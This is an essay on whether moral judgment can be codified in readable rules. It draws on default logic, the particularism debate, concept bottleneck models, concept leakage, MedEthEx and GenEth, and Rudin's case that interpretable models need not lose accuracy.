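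Bluffing at poker is harder to fit into this account, because it is permissible even though no rival principle seems to require it. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong in privileged, or normal, conditions. Conditions are not normal when a murderer at the door wants information, or when people play a game in which deception is part of the fun. In the game, the rule against lying loses its point. Lance and Little compare moral generalizations with "tigers have stripes", which is true even if a few tigers have none.

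An "other things being equal" clause needs some content. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, points out that "breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal" explains nothing if it only means that breaking promises is wrong except when it isn't. He describes principles that avoid this by including the reason behind the rule. For example, inequality may be bad because it is unfair or doesn't benefit everyone. If so, it may not be bad when it results from the free choices of those who have less, or when it makes everyone better off. The same explanation covers the rule and its exceptions, so someone who understands it could recognise an unlisted exception.

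Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend default principles, which state that a feature provides a reason, other things being equal. They think that ordinary moral knowledge presupposes only these principles, but that the practical wisdom to judge reliably in new situations presupposes a full set of exceptionless principles, with a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters that operate in regular ways.

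### A derivation in Horty's logic

Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, developed a logic in which default rules have priorities. The facts *trigger* a default when its condition is true. A triggered default *defeats* a lower-ranked one if their conclusions conflict. For lies outside games, we could use three defaults, from the lowest priority to the highest:

- d₁: if an act is a lie, it is wrong.
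- d₂: if a lie saves a life, it is not wrong.
- d₃: if a lie breaks a promise, it is wrong.

Suppose Jill tells a lie that saves a life, and she has made no promise. The facts trigger d₁ and d₂. Their conclusions conflict and d₂ ranks higher, so d₂ defeats d₁, and the lie is not wrong. If she had promised to tell the truth, the facts would also trigger d₃, which defeats d₂, and the lie would be wrong.

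In this second case d₁ remains defeated, because in Horty's basic system a triggered higher-priority default defeats it even if that default is itself defeated. So Jill's lie is wrong because it breaks a promise. In the FOLD-style version, the promise only cancels the exception, and the lie is wrong because it is a lie. The two systems give different reasons for this verdict, but they agree on every verdict, so they would get the same fidelity score.

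Games require something else, because a bluff is permissible even if the player promised to tell the truth. Horty allows a default to *exclude* another, which removes it from consideration. "If a lie is part of a game, exclude d₁ and d₃" leaves no default that makes a bluff wrong. Exclusion corresponds to what holists call a defeater, since the reason disappears without being outweighed. For Horty, having taken a drug that makes red things look blue also excludes the default that things that look red are red. Reasons in this logic can therefore vary as much as holists say they do, even though all its rules are general.

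### Whether this is a middle position

A finite set of Horty's defaults with a complete ranking is a code, because a computer could apply it without judgment. If the ranking is incomplete, the logic may allow two opposite verdicts, which leaves a gap in the code. FOLD programs are codes too. They treat an exception as absent unless a listed condition shows that it is present, so the list of exceptions is closed. Holton's "that's it" looks similar, but it covers every moral principle, including those nobody has stated.

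This difference suggests a dilemma for anyone who sees principles with exceptions as a compromise between generalism and particularism. If someone can list all the exceptions, the principle is shorthand for a longer code, as the 56 conditions are shorthand for 7,776 flat rules. If recognising an exception takes judgment that the principle doesn't express, the principle doesn't settle the case, and two people could accept the same principle and disagree about a new case without either misapplying it.

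Generalists can reply, in an argument Väyrynen sets out, that the list of exceptions must be finite. Both sides agree that people sometimes know whether an act is right. On a holist view, this knowledge requires sensitivity to reasons, to whatever might defeat or enable them, and to whatever might interfere with those factors in turn. People have limited minds, so they could not judge reliably if there were infinitely many relevant factors. On the generalist view, a person who recognises an exception "by judgment" is using a list she can't write down, which is opaque codification.

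Particularists have a good answer. Mark Schroeder objects that we regularly gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles, and that the argument assumes too much about how far practical wisdom extends. Someone who judges well in the situations she is likely to meet doesn't need a rule for every possible one. Väyrynen himself says that generalists have to explain why limits on human knowledge should limit the complexity of moral facts. I would add that even if the argument works, it doesn't show the list is short enough to read.

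The best defence of a middle position is Väyrynen's idea that a principle can include the reason for its own exceptions. Such a principle guides judgment about new cases, which a bare "other things being equal" cannot do. Generalists can also point out that even plain rules take some judgment to apply. For example, it is unclear whether a war memorial in the form of a Jeep breaks the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's rule "no vehicles in the park". The particularist will reply that anyone applying a principle about unfair inequality still has to decide which inequalities are unfair. If "unfair" has a finite definition, the principle is part of a code after all, and if it doesn't, applying the word still takes judgment that the principle doesn't state.

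I think particularists are right that ethics cannot be codified in a finite set of rules. Such a set either settles the cases or does not, and hedging the rules does not create a third possibility. But people can still use a principle that requires judgment to explain why an act is wrong and to know what to look for, and particularists who deny that principles have any important role in morality have not shown otherwise.

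## Rules stated over moral concepts instead of raw inputs

A word like "unfair" lets a short principle cover many cases, and a change of vocabulary can shorten almost any set of rules. Suppose a network judges acts from descriptions that use 40 different verbs for interfering with a person, such as "restrain", "sedate" and "follow". It condemns each act unless the person agreed or there was an emergency. Writing one rule per verb takes 120 conditions, three for each. With the word "interferes", the rules need only one rule with three conditions and a definition that lists the 40 verbs. If ten more rules of the same kind apply to these verbs, the first version grows to 1,320 conditions and the second to 73, counting each verb in the definition as a condition.

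The second version is shorter because it includes the definition only once. If the network's inputs were photographs instead of verbs, the definition would have to specify which patterns of pixels show one person restraining another, and nobody knows a readable way to do that.

In Guarini's example, Jack rapes Jill and Huey enslaves Dewy. The two descriptions share no features, so someone who has learned that both acts are wrong but has no concept of autonomy may see nothing else in common between them. Once she learns the concept, the cases look alike because both victims lose control over their own lives. Guarini's small network could not make this step because it can process only the phrases in its training cases. He suggests adding a separate system that would determine whether a case involves a violation of autonomy and pass the result to the network, which would need some further training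 to use it. He calls this sketch too simple, partly because a person's view of whether autonomy is at stake may depend on how she has already classified the act.

### From input to concepts to verdict

Guarini's proposal resembles a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that has to express its input in concepts chosen by people before it can give an answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any network into one:

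1. People label each training example with its concepts as well as the correct answer. For knee x-rays, the answer was the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts were signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint.
2. The designers resize one layer of the network so that it has exactly one unit for each concept.
3. Training pushes each unit's output towards the label for its concept.
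4. The remaining layers compute the answer from these units alone.

The two halves can learn separately, with the second half training on the true concepts, or in sequence, with the second half training on the first half's predictions. They can also learn together, with a number λ setting how much errors about concepts count relative to errors in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared all three methods with a standard network on the x-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour for the birds.

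| | Birds misidentified | Typical error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential training | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

Predicting through the concepts did not increase error on the x-rays, but raised it by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on the birds. When Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched their species, the standard network misidentified 62.7 per cent and the jointly trained bottleneck model 48.2 per cent.

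A user can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With a moral network, someone could point out that the patient had in fact consented and check whether the verdict changed. This works only if the units still stand for their concepts. In one jointly trained model with a very low λ, supplying the true concepts made the answers slightly worse.

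A concept bottleneck does not by itself produce rules. In the x-ray model, another small network computed the answer from the concepts. The bird model used a weighted sum of 112 concepts for each of 200 species, which makes 22,400 weights. Extraction methods for networks with yes-or-no inputs could turn this step into rules, using concepts such as "has a red wing" as inputs instead of pixels.

### Concepts found after training

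People must label the concepts in advance, which is expensive, and the labels may not match what an existing network uses. Post-hoc methods look for concepts in an already trained network. The simplest is a *linear probe*, which predicts a concept from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues' probes got 9.3 per cent of the concepts wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 per cent for the bottleneck models. Even a successful probe shows only that the network contains information about a concept, not that it uses that information.

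Sparse autoencoders need no labels at all. A sparse autoencoder takes a list x of a network's internal values, turns it into a list z that may be much longer, and tries to rebuild x from z. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The second term puts a price on every number in z that isn't zero, so only a few are active for any one input. The hope is that each stands for something a person would recognise. *Position* (2025) distinguishes a concept, which is a characteristic that an input may or may not have, from an *interpretable feature*, which is a number in z that tracks one concept.

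The resulting vocabulary can be far too large to read. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) builds a bottleneck from such features and describes each image as a combination of them, but its search for the right number of features per image starts at 650.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the vocabulary by choosing only the features that a task needs. The method first trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the internal values of a large model. It then builds a simple classifier, a weighted sum of features, one feature at a time. Each round finds the examples on which the two classifiers differ most, looks for parts of those examples that only the teacher uses, and adds the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference.

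When sorting news articles by topic, about 94 features gave an accuracy of 90.36 per cent, compared with 90.42 per cent for a weighted sum of all 31,477 active features. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 features gave 76.0 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent for 25,893. Skin lesions were harder, and the classifier needed 135 features to reach 90 per cent of its best accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98 per cent. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and a weak teacher.

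The number of features also varied from case to case. In one set of photographs, the classifier needed only two features to identify a gorilla with 90 per cent confidence, but 14 to identify a polar bear with 95 per cent confidence. Similarly, a few moral concepts might settle ordinary cases, while many more might bear on a dilemma.

These accuracies do not show how closely the simple classifier followed its teacher. On the news articles, the teacher was about 90.5 per cent accurate, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 81 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, averaged over the topics. Stammer and colleagues chose the features to match the teacher but trained the final classifier on the correct answers, which mixes Zhou's two goals of explaining a network and replacing it. They also warn that if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the chosen features will reproduce it.

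The names of the features also introduce error. In a test on the news articles, one language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict how active the feature would be on new texts. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the true values. A rule that mentions a feature by name may therefore mean something quite different from what a reader thinks.

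### Learning logical rules over concepts

A weighted sum of 94 features is still hard to use in an argument, so some researchers learn logical rules over the concepts instead. *CLMN* (2025) does this for language models. For each pair of a concept and a possible answer, one small network estimates whether the concept's presence counts for or against the answer, and another estimates how relevant the concept is to the text. Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, then combines these estimates into a rule. According to the paper, a classifier using only these rules would perform badly because it would ignore much of the information in the text.

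*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) presents a method for tasks in which the concepts alone are not enough. For each concept, the method stores several learned rules that define it in terms of other concepts. For "betrayal", these might be "broke a promise that someone relied on" and "revealed a secret told in confidence". For each case, a neural network chooses a rule, and the program then applies it exactly. A reader can check every step except the choice of rule.

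One can also write the rule first and train only the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) studies such models, in which a fixed logical formula links the concepts to the answer. They can give correct answers while getting the concepts wrong. Suppose the formula is "an act is wrong if it harms someone or breaks a promise", and the training data include only the verdicts. A network that labelled every harm a broken promise and every broken promise a harm would still get every verdict right.

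### Concept leakage

Even when people have labelled the concepts, a network's prediction of a concept can carry information that the concept itself does not contain, which is called *concept leakage*. Suppose a network must classify lies as wrong if they break a promise and as permissible otherwise, and its only concept is "lie". The true concept cannot separate the two kinds, but the unit for "lie" outputs a number, and training could make that number 0.9 for lies that break a promise and 0.7 for the rest. If both numbers are read as "yes, this is a lie", the unit looks perfectly accurate. The last step of the network can then classify everything above 0.8 as wrong and be right every time, although promises appear nowhere in the explanation.

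Researchers state the definition in terms of mutual information, I, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the predicted one and Y the answer. If we consider only the lies, and half of them break a promise, the true concept reveals nothing about the verdict and the unit's output reveals one bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates this *task leakage* from *inter-concept leakage*, in which one predicted concept contains extra information about another.

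Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that had to classify people as male or female encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The same paper proposes a test that sorts the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, adds them one at a time, and checks whether the learned concepts predict the answer better than the true ones. If so, the learned concepts must contain extra information.

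Low leakage can also be a bad sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four types of model, with one training run each. Task leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a model that represents each concept as a list of numbers, and 0.108 for one that represents concepts as probability distributions. The fourth type scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts.

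One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example about lies, rounding turns both 0.9 and 0.7 into "yes", and the network can then only guess which lies are wrong. The loss of accuracy shows how much the vocabulary leaves out. Some designers avoid this loss by adding a bypass that carries information from the input straight to the answer. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, closing such a bypass can make the answers substantially worse, so those models relied partly on information that bypassed the concepts.

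People's moral vocabulary can leak too. Someone may call a remark "cruel" partly because she has already decided it was wrong. The rule "cruel remarks are wrong" would then agree with her verdicts almost perfectly without explaining them.

### MedEthEx and GenEth

Concepts that people supply by hand cannot leak from a network in this way. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson took this approach in MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical dilemmas. It builds on the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that ethics involves several duties that can conflict, with no single principle covering them all. People describe each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates duties such as avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, and say which of two actions is better. The program then looks for a rule that reproduces these preferences, using *inductive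 logic programming*, a method that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) explains that the program learns a relation written supersedes(A1, A2), meaning that action A1 is preferable to A2.

One dilemma was whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx learned the rule that the worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

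We can write this rule in numbers. Suppose each action gets a score from −2 to 2 on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order, and we subtract the scores for accepting the refusal from the scores for challenging it. The rule could then be

((1, −4, −2), (−4, 3, −2)).

Each inner list gives the smallest difference required on each duty, and the worker should challenge the refusal if the differences satisfy either list. The lowest possible difference is −4, so a −4 in a list means there is no requirement on that duty. Suppose a confused patient refuses an antibiotic. Challenging him scores 1, 1 and −1, and accepting his decision scores −1, −1 and 1. The differences are 2, 2 and −2, which satisfy the first list, so the worker should challenge him. If his refusal rests on a settled religious belief, accepting it scores 2 on autonomy instead of 1. The autonomy difference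 is then −3, which satisfies neither list, so the worker should accept his decision.

The Andersons' later program, GenEth, stores its principles as lists of whole numbers like these and can be used in other areas. It derives the principles from a dialogue with ethicists (Anderson and Anderson, *GenEth*). *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how GenEth turns each ethically relevant feature of a situation into a duty to increase or reduce that feature. A care robot's duties included keeping commitments, staying ready for use and preventing a person from being immobile for too long. The program can justify a choice by showing how the two actions compared on each duty and citing the principle. In a test, ethicists agreed with GenEth's judgment on 123 of 140 questions, about 88 per cent.

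These principles are short enough for people to read in full and argue about. But the programs start from the scores. Deciding that a frightened patient's refusal is only partly autonomous, and so should score 1 instead of 2, may be the hardest part of the case, and neither program does it.

### The shapelessness argument

McDowell and David McNaughton gave a reason to think that no rule stated in non-moral terms could identify the acts to which a moral concept applies. According to the shapelessness argument, those acts may have nothing in common that can be described without moral terms. Cruel acts, for example, can include mocking a child, withholding a letter, telling the truth at the wrong moment and saying nothing at all.

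In McDowell's 1981 version, an outsider wants to learn such a word from its use in a community whose concerns she doesn't share. She has a full physical and psychological description of every act the community has called cruel. McDowell doubts that she could predict how the community would classify new acts. Members can do this because they see what makes cruelty matter. If cruel acts had a common shape in non-moral terms, the outsider could find it and classify new acts without this understanding, so the concept may have no such shape.

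The argument is compatible with supervenience. A complete table of cruel acts would still exist, but the acts in it would have nothing in common except being cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McNaughton therefore denied that any principles state in entirely non-normative terms when a moral word applies.

The inference from the outsider's failure to the absence of a shape is weak. She might fail because the pattern is too complicated for her, just as most people would fail to continue a series generated by a long formula. A concept detector trained on descriptions without moral terms is in much the same position as the outsider, but can use far more examples. If it classified new kinds of cruelty as members of the community do, cruelty would have enough of a non-moral pattern for a finite set of weights to capture, at least over the cases tested. This would count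 against the claim that there is no pattern at all. McDowell could still hold that nobody can state the pattern without using the concept of cruelty, since millions of weights are not such a statement. The low error rates of the bird models are little guide here, because wing colour has an obvious physical pattern.

### Whether concept rules codify ethics

Rules over concepts can look like a successful codification when they have only moved the difficult part into the meanings of the concepts. For example, the four-condition rule about lying says that a lie outside a game is wrong, unless it saves a life and the speaker made no promise. We could replace "a lie outside a game" with "dishonest", on the ground that a bluff at poker is not dishonest. The rule would then have three conditions and the same fidelity, but whoever applies it would have to know that "dishonest" excludes lies told in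 games.

Like the principle about unfair inequality, a rule about dishonesty is part of a code only if something can detect dishonesty without further judgment. If the detector is a network, the codification is opaque and its length has to include the network's weights. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, a large image network detected the concepts, and a single layer of weighted sums predicted the species from them. Studies can avoid the problem by starting from cases that people have already described in the relevant terms. For example, the small network in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) learned from the Moral Machine, an online survey of trolley-style dilemmas.

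Generalists can reply that rules linking moral concepts can still be informative. Väyrynen points out that "murder is always wrong" is trivial if "murder" means wrongful killing. But G. E. Moore held that the right act is the one that produces the most good, and Ross denied it. Both used the words "right" and "good" competently, so the meanings of those words don't settle whether the principle is true. The principle that MedEthEx learned is informative in the same way, because two doctors could agree on every score for a case and still disagree about whether to challenge the patient.

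Particularists disagree about such rules. McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept some of them, while Dancy rejects them all. Some particularists think that an act can be worse for being honest or better for being cruel. If they are right, the holism of reasons applies to moral concepts too, and stating rules in terms of those concepts will not remove the exceptions.

The generalist reply seems right but incomplete. Rules over concepts can codify how moral considerations bear on one another, which is a substantial part of ethics, but they leave open how to recognise those considerations. How much the rules explain depends on whether people can recognise the considerations without first reaching a verdict. If two people who disagree about whether an act was wrong still agree that it was dishonest, its dishonesty gives independent support to a verdict. But if they apply the word only to acts they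 already condemn, a rule about dishonesty will have high fidelity to their judgments because the word already contains the verdict, just as a leaking bottleneck has high accuracy because its concepts carry extra information about the label.

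## Whether readable models must be less accurate

Most of the losses described so far come from simplifying one particular network. They don't show whether the best readable model for a task has to be less accurate than the best unreadable one. A rule list can disagree with a network on many cases and still be just as accurate, because the two can make different mistakes.

### Breiman's case for a conflict

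Breiman (2001), the statistician behind born-again trees, argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, in which 50 or 100 trees vote on each case, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

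His main evidence was a comparison on ten datasets. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten, though the size of the gap varied. These are six of his results, as the percentage of new cases that each method got wrong:

| | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
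| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |

Breiman advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works. Rule extraction follows the same order.

### Rudin's reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures. On such data, she says, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

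*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that Breiman compared forests with poor examples of simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses questions by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, so it may have missed good small trees. Computers can now find accurate small trees within minutes, even for large datasets. This is a fair objection to Breiman's inference, but the essay does not repeat his ten comparisons with better trees, so it does not show how much of each gap would remain.

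Rudin also thinks that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending has to change steadily with age. A *generalized additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so the predicted risk can fall with age and then level off. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper.

An additive model of moral judgment would be a set of contributory principles. Each feature would add or subtract a fixed amount regardless of the others, so the model could not represent a defeater or an enabler unless it included terms for combinations of features. Dancy would therefore expect such models to fail in ethics even if they succeed in credit scoring.

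Rudin's earliest support comes from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, wrote in a comment on Breiman's paper that every model with between 27 and 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test cases. Adjustments for particular groups of customers never helped, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. In 2018, a credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build an unreadable model and explain it afterwards. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize.

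Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A scorecard with 27 characteristics is readable in the sense that it fits on a page and a lender can look things up in it, but nobody could hold it in mind as a premise. It would probably not be surveyable in Guarini's sense.

### Three rules for predicting arrest

Rudin's most famous example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will reoffend. She compares it with this list:

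1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list came from CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop. It finds the rule list with the lowest value of

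share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A short list is therefore easier to apply correctly as well as easier to read.

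This comparison shows only that a short list of rules can match a secret score, not that it can match the best unreadable model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it. She also cites studies in which readable and standard machine-learning methods were about equally accurate for many kinds of crime and several definitions of reoffending, and these are better evidence for her general claim.

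COMPAS also illustrates how a surrogate can mislead people about which variables a model uses. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to it, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Criminologists objected that the inference was unsound, and Rudin agrees. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race could have contributed to the surrogate only by compensating for its errors about age and criminal history. Rules extracted from a moral network could likewise have high fidelity and still mention a consideration that the network never used.

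### Comparisons across many datasets

A single example can be an exception, so comparisons over many datasets are more informative. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, studied 52 public datasets. They allowed decision trees to grow deeper, or formulas to include higher powers, and recorded the error of the best model at each level. On every dataset, the training error first fell and then stayed roughly constant as complexity increased. Training error understates the case for simplicity, because extra complexity usually helps a model fit its own training examples.

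More recent results are mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three unreadable methods with two readable ones, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) and decision trees, on seven datasets. It uses the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every possible answer equal weight, however rare. On five datasets, the better readable method scored between 0.015 and 0.042 below the best unreadable one. On the other two, it scored 0.098 and 0.190 below. The gap was often small, but that could not be assumed in advance.

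The paper's own method, also called XNNTab, predicts from features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network. It scored within 0.02 of the best unreadable method on six datasets and 0.064 behind on the seventh. It is readable only if the descriptions of its features are accurate, and in AnyBottle's test they often were not.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, the best methods were usually explainable boosting machines, a form of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. This ranking could be predicted from the characteristics of a dataset, but its predictability differed between these tasks and classification. Moral verdicts are usually classifications, so the ranking may be a poor guide to which readable method would suit them. Methods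 that search for very small models took significantly longer to train. The study compares readable methods only with one another, so it cannot show whether the best of them is as accurate as an unreadable one.

### Images and language

Readable models do much worse when the inputs are pixels or words. In Breiman's digit task, where the input was 256 grey-scale values, the single tree made nearly three times as many errors as the forest, and a neural network designed for the task did better than both, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language, and she attributes this to the absence of noise. A photograph of a chair is always a photograph of a chair, she says, so a more powerful model has more to learn.

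She does think some kinds of readability are possible for images. Her group built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. For example, they classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But an unreadable network still finds the parts and judges how similar they are, so a person can follow only the last step, as in a concept bottleneck model.

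In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network easier to read. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, increasing the share of zeros as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

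They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as possible, by fixing each at its average value, while keeping the error on the task below a set level. The remaining units form a *circuit*. They measured readability by the number of connections in the circuits, and capability by how well the full model predicted code in general.

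At the same level of general capability, the circuits of sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both. How much capability is lost for readability therefore depends on how large a model one can train.

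The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records whether it was single or double, and a later step copies this record to the end of the text. Another circuit decides whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model write only one closing bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake. The circuit is the kind of explanation Zhou wanted, because it reproduces the network's errors.

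The researchers spent about a day interpreting each circuit by hand, and they chose three that looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes both as obstacles. There has been progress on a smaller scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models.

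Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with links that translate between their internal values. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. They call these results preliminary and acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If that is true of moral judgment, a larger sparse model would not make it readable.

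### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin and her colleagues have tried to explain why simple models do so well on tables of data and so badly on images. Their answer is noise in the recorded outcomes. Whether a released prisoner reoffends depends partly on events that no database contains, such as whether he finds a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, set out the argument in four steps:

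1. Noise makes a model's measured errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 per cent of cases, and someone then flips 20 per cent of the recorded answers at random. The model now appears to be wrong on 26 per cent. For an error rate e, the variance is e(1 − e), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. Greater variance makes the training data a worse guide to new cases. With 100 training examples, the measured error rate of this model typically differs from the true one by about 4.4 percentage points instead of 3. A search among many complex models is then more likely to pick one that was merely lucky.
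3. Analysts notice that their models do worse on new cases than on the training examples, and choose a simpler type of model. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree, as judged on cases kept out of training, became smaller.
4. Among simpler models, a larger share perform nearly as well as the best one. Each extra level of questions adds bad trees much faster than good ones. The researchers proved this for certain decision trees under stated assumptions and observed the pattern across 19 datasets. If many models are good, an even simpler one is probably among them.

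The set of nearly equally good models is called the *Rashomon set*, and the last step depends mostly on its size. Semenova, Rudin and Parr had earlier calculated how large it needs to be. If 1 per cent of 100,000 possible models are good, a random selection of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the selection has to contain 5,156.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge, however, that simple models are not a random selection. The calculation is a reasonable guide only if simple models are spread fairly evenly among the complex ones. That assumption fails when the task is to answer 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, because no rule with a single condition does better than chance. The size of the true Rashomon set also depends on unseen cases, so researchers can only estimate it.

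Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25 per cent of the answers in 12 datasets and counted all the good decision trees of limited depth. On average, the number rose with the noise. Datasets that were already hard to predict, such as those on reoffending and credit, had more good trees than cleaner ones, such as the MONK puzzles. The researchers say the evidence linking noise to the number of good models is mostly experimental, without tight mathematical bounds. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which restates the argument, calls it one theory of why so many datasets have many good models.

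Breiman's results fit the theory fairly well. The gap in accuracy between forest and tree was smallest for diabetes, where both were wrong about a quarter of the time, and large for letters and digits, which have little noise. The glass dataset is an exception, with many errors and a wide gap, though it has only 214 examples of six types of glass.

Noise lowers the best accuracy that any model can reach, so a complex model has less room to outperform a simple one, even though the simple model does not improve.

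### What this predicts for moral verdicts

Moral verdicts are noisy when people read the same description and disagree. Suppose a dataset records one person's verdict on each case. On half the cases, 95 per cent of people agree. On the other half, they split 60 to 40. A model that always predicted the majority view would be right 77.5 per cent of the time. A short moral code that got every clear case right and guessed on the contested ones would be right 72.5 per cent of the time, which looks almost as good.

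If the dataset recorded the majority's verdict instead, the first model would score 100 per cent and the short code 75, although the code would miss the same things in both tests. So if the noise argument is right, short codes will do nearly as well as large networks when each verdict comes from one person, and will fall behind when researchers combine many people's verdicts.

Disagreement is not always random. If people disagree because of their religion or upbringing, a model given these facts could predict their verdicts better, and some of the apparent noise would disappear. Particularists could add that people may respond to features of a situation that its description leaves out. If so, a simple code would match the best model because both lacked the same information.

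The theory predicts less success for short codes when cases are described in ordinary language. It assumes that simple models can approximate complex ones, but a short rule about which words occur in a story cannot approximate a model that understands the story. Readers can also usually tell whether a story describes a lie, so this part of the task is more like recognising a chair. The theory therefore suggests that unreadable networks will be needed to find the morally relevant features in a text. Once those features are known, short rules may predict people's verdicts about as well as any other model.

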